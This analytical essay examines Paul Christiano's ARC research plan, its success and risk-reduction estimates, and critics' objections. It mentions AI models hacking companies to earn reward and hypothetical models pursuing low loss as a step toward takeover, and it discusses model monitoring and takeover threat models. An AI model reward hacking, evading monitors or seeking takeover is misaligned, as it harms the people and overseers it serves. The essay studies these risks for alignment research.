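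ARC still uses the breaker's half of the game to check whether such a loss would work. Christiano says researchers would test such an algorithm against hypothetical models, such as one that pursues a low loss by any means, or one that pursues it only as a step towards taking over. So the new plan still uses the worst-case method to look for flaws, even though it starts from two uncertain claims.

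ARC could also wait until existing methods fail and look for new ones then. Christiano expects developers could gain months or years by slowing down, but thinks a delay of four years is less likely than not. Immediate threats would take up most people's attention during that time, and AI systems might produce research that looks good but isn't sound. He also doubts that the failures would teach researchers much. In his view, a model that hacks a company to earn reward and a much smarter model that tries to take over a government are doing similar things.

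Christiano therefore wants to do some of the thinking now. He cites an essay he wrote in 2016, which he considers a good description of the AI of 2026, as evidence that such early work can stay relevant. He expects smaller changes between now and broadly superhuman AI than in the last ten years. A single forecast that its own author judges successful is modest support for this.

### What a 10% chance is worth

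Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes human researchers unnecessary. To achieve them, ARC would have to explain trained models automatically and efficiently, extend this to models trained on real-world data, and use the explanations to answer questions it can't answer by sampling.

This figure implies that more than two things have to go right. Suppose "very likely" means a 90% chance that explanations exist, and "less than 50-50" means a 40% chance that they can be found. Both would then be true 36% of the time. For the total to be 10%, ARC would reach its goals in only about 28% of those cases. The rest of the risk must lie in the extension to real data, the quality of the estimates or running out of time.

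Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by "a couple percent", for example from 20% to 19.6%. This is 2% of the original risk, or 0.4 percentage points, so reading "a couple percent" as two percentage points overstates the reduction fivefold. A 10% chance of success could lower a 20% risk by two points only if success eliminated the risk and was due entirely to ARC's current work.

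The smaller figure fits Christiano's other numbers. A 2% reduction in risk means that ARC's current work adds four percentage points to the chance of success if success would halve the risk, or 2.5 points if success would cut it by 80%. These figures allow for the possibility that somebody would have succeeded anyway, and he also counts some smaller benefits of ARC's work. His estimate is still large for a single organization, and it depends almost entirely on his own guesses.

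He also values the plan because it may fail quickly. If ARC's bets are wrong, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out between February and August 2027, six to twelve months after his August post. A vague plan rarely gives researchers a reason to stop, so ten people could pursue a hopeless idea for five years and spend 50 years of work on it. If they found out after one year, they would have spent ten and could move on.

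The bet on how much compute the methods need is easier to give up than the claim that explanations exist, but ARC would still have to decide when it had tried enough methods before giving it up. Outsiders can already test part of the work, though only on random networks, through the estimation contest that ARC runs with the platform AIcrowd.

ARC may not have much time to test its bets. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he now sees a meaningful risk that rapidly accelerating AI leads to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He thinks fully automating AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years. If it takes several months, ARC will need a finished method while it is still finding out whether its bets are sound. ARC hopes to speed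 up too, and is hiring an engineer to automate as much of its research as possible.

### Whether success would be enough

Some readers of *Returning to ARC* doubted that good explanations would reduce the risk as much as Christiano thinks. One commenter argued that alignment isn't a property of a model. To judge whether an employee did what a manager intended, for example, we need to know what the request was for, whether the manager was mistaken, and how the result affected other people. Even a complete account of a model's computations would not show which of these things matter.

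Christiano's replies to other commenters suggest a partial answer. The owner could ask ARC's estimator how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. The estimate should jump when the model starts trying to take over, even though the estimator would never report that the model is "trying" to do so. This question requires only a judgement about what people would find horribly wrong, not a theory of human intentions.

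It doesn't work for a takeover that no investigation would uncover, which is the SmartVault owner's original problem. Christiano has some ideas about how to handle that case but calls them "far from a complete story".

Another commenter pointed out that this research could speed up AI progress. If researchers can find very compact explanations of how models accomplish difficult tasks, they can probably use them to build more efficient models. The faster progress would cancel some of the reduction in risk, which is already small.

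### Throwing away strategies that might have worked

Critics can also object that the game discards good ideas. If the baseline produced an honest reporter nine times out of ten, it would be very useful to developers, but it would still count as a failure under ARC's rules. Shlegeris strengthens this objection by observing that how often a method fails matters when nothing is optimizing against you.

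The best reply is that other people can still use a strategy that ARC has rejected. Christiano and colleagues expect that a practical attempt at ELK would use many of the ideas in their report, including simple ones that fail in the worst case. In *My research methodology*, Christiano recommends doing theoretical and applied work in parallel, because teams need practice making alignment techniques work and experiments may reveal facts that make the problem easier. By 2026, he thought scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work, with only "a bit of effort" going into fundamentally new methods. He explains this in a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, where he also says he underrated scientific understanding in 2016.

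The force of the objection therefore depends on how many researchers play the game. The game would do harm if so many played it that nobody developed the strategies it rules out. The 2021 report encouraged a move in that direction by calling for many more alignment researchers to adopt the game, including those who mainly do experiments. If a small group plays it while most of the field does something else, the main loss is that group's time.

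### Optimism about a technique nobody has built

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his pessimism about alignment, was among the commenters who objected when Christiano called egregious misalignment a strange but avoidable failure. Yudkowsky feared that newcomers would conclude that a large model trained on human ratings is safe unless somebody adds unusual code to it. He thought Christiano agreed that every simple scheme anyone could write down would fail. If so, Christiano's calm description relied on some "exotic doing-stuff-right technology that does not exist". Yudkowsky would count a method as existing if someone could describe it concretely enough for an ordinary machine-learning engineer to write a skeleton of the code.

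Christiano disagreed with most of the argument. He replied that misalignment may be the default result of optimizing for almost anything, but that doesn't make it the default result of people's attempts to build useful AI. He said that techniques not yet invented might remove 25–50% of the total risk, but that they weren't the main source of his optimism. More of the disagreement came from his belief that "winging it" would probably work long enough for early AI systems to change the situation completely. He also spent much of his time trying to convince machine-learning researchers to be *more* afraid.

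The reply answers the charge that Christiano was hiding a reliance on future inventions. But it makes his overall optimism depend on a guess about how well improvised methods work on real systems, the kind of guess his research was supposed to avoid. That optimism now looks weaker, because Christiano says in his September statement that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level.

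Yudkowsky's test is still fair to apply to the missing technique, and ARC does not yet pass it because it has no automatic explainer for trained networks. But readers are less likely to be misled about this than in 2021, because Christiano now attaches a figure of 10% to the plan.

### How good the existing methods are

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* found it strange to ask whether current methods will scale to superhuman AI when, by Christiano's own account, they haven't aligned today's models. The commenter saw developers using little besides reinforcement learning, in which they reward the behaviour they want. Companies had invested very different amounts in alignment, yet their models had caused security incidents at roughly similar rates. Supervision was so poor that developers took weeks to notice that their models were hacking other companies.

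Christiano answered that he included ordinary methods among existing techniques, such as adjusting the training environments, training a model on documents about how it should behave, or having another model monitor its use. The commenter saw very little reason to expect this to work for superintelligence, but agreed that it was not impossible.

If the commenter is right that 20–30% is too low, Christiano is too optimistic about the future, but his case for ARC is stronger. In the invented example, a backup with a 10% chance of working removes 2.5 percentage points of risk if the other methods have a 25% chance of all failing, and 6 points if that chance is 60%.

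The immaturity of current methods can also count *against* ARC. If developers have barely begun to use these methods properly, more work on them may reduce the risk faster than a search for a new theory that is unlikely to succeed. Christiano agrees that developers could push existing methods much harder, and he calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. He thinks it fairly likely that these methods could in principle work all the way to superhuman AI, but that an AI takes over anyway because people implement them badly.

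Another commenter asked how this fits with a total takeover risk of only about 20–30%. Christiano replied that even if existing methods break down, people might avoid a takeover by finding new methods or by agreeing not to build uncontrollable AI. Suppose the total risk is 25%, existing methods have a 25% chance of breaking down, and half of those breakdowns end in a takeover. Breakdowns then account for 12.5 percentage points of the risk. The other 12.5 points come from the 75% of cases in which the methods could have worked, where about one in six ends in a takeover. Half of the risk would therefore remain even if ARC's plan prevented a takeover in every case where existing methods break down, unless the plan also helped developers who used workable methods badly.
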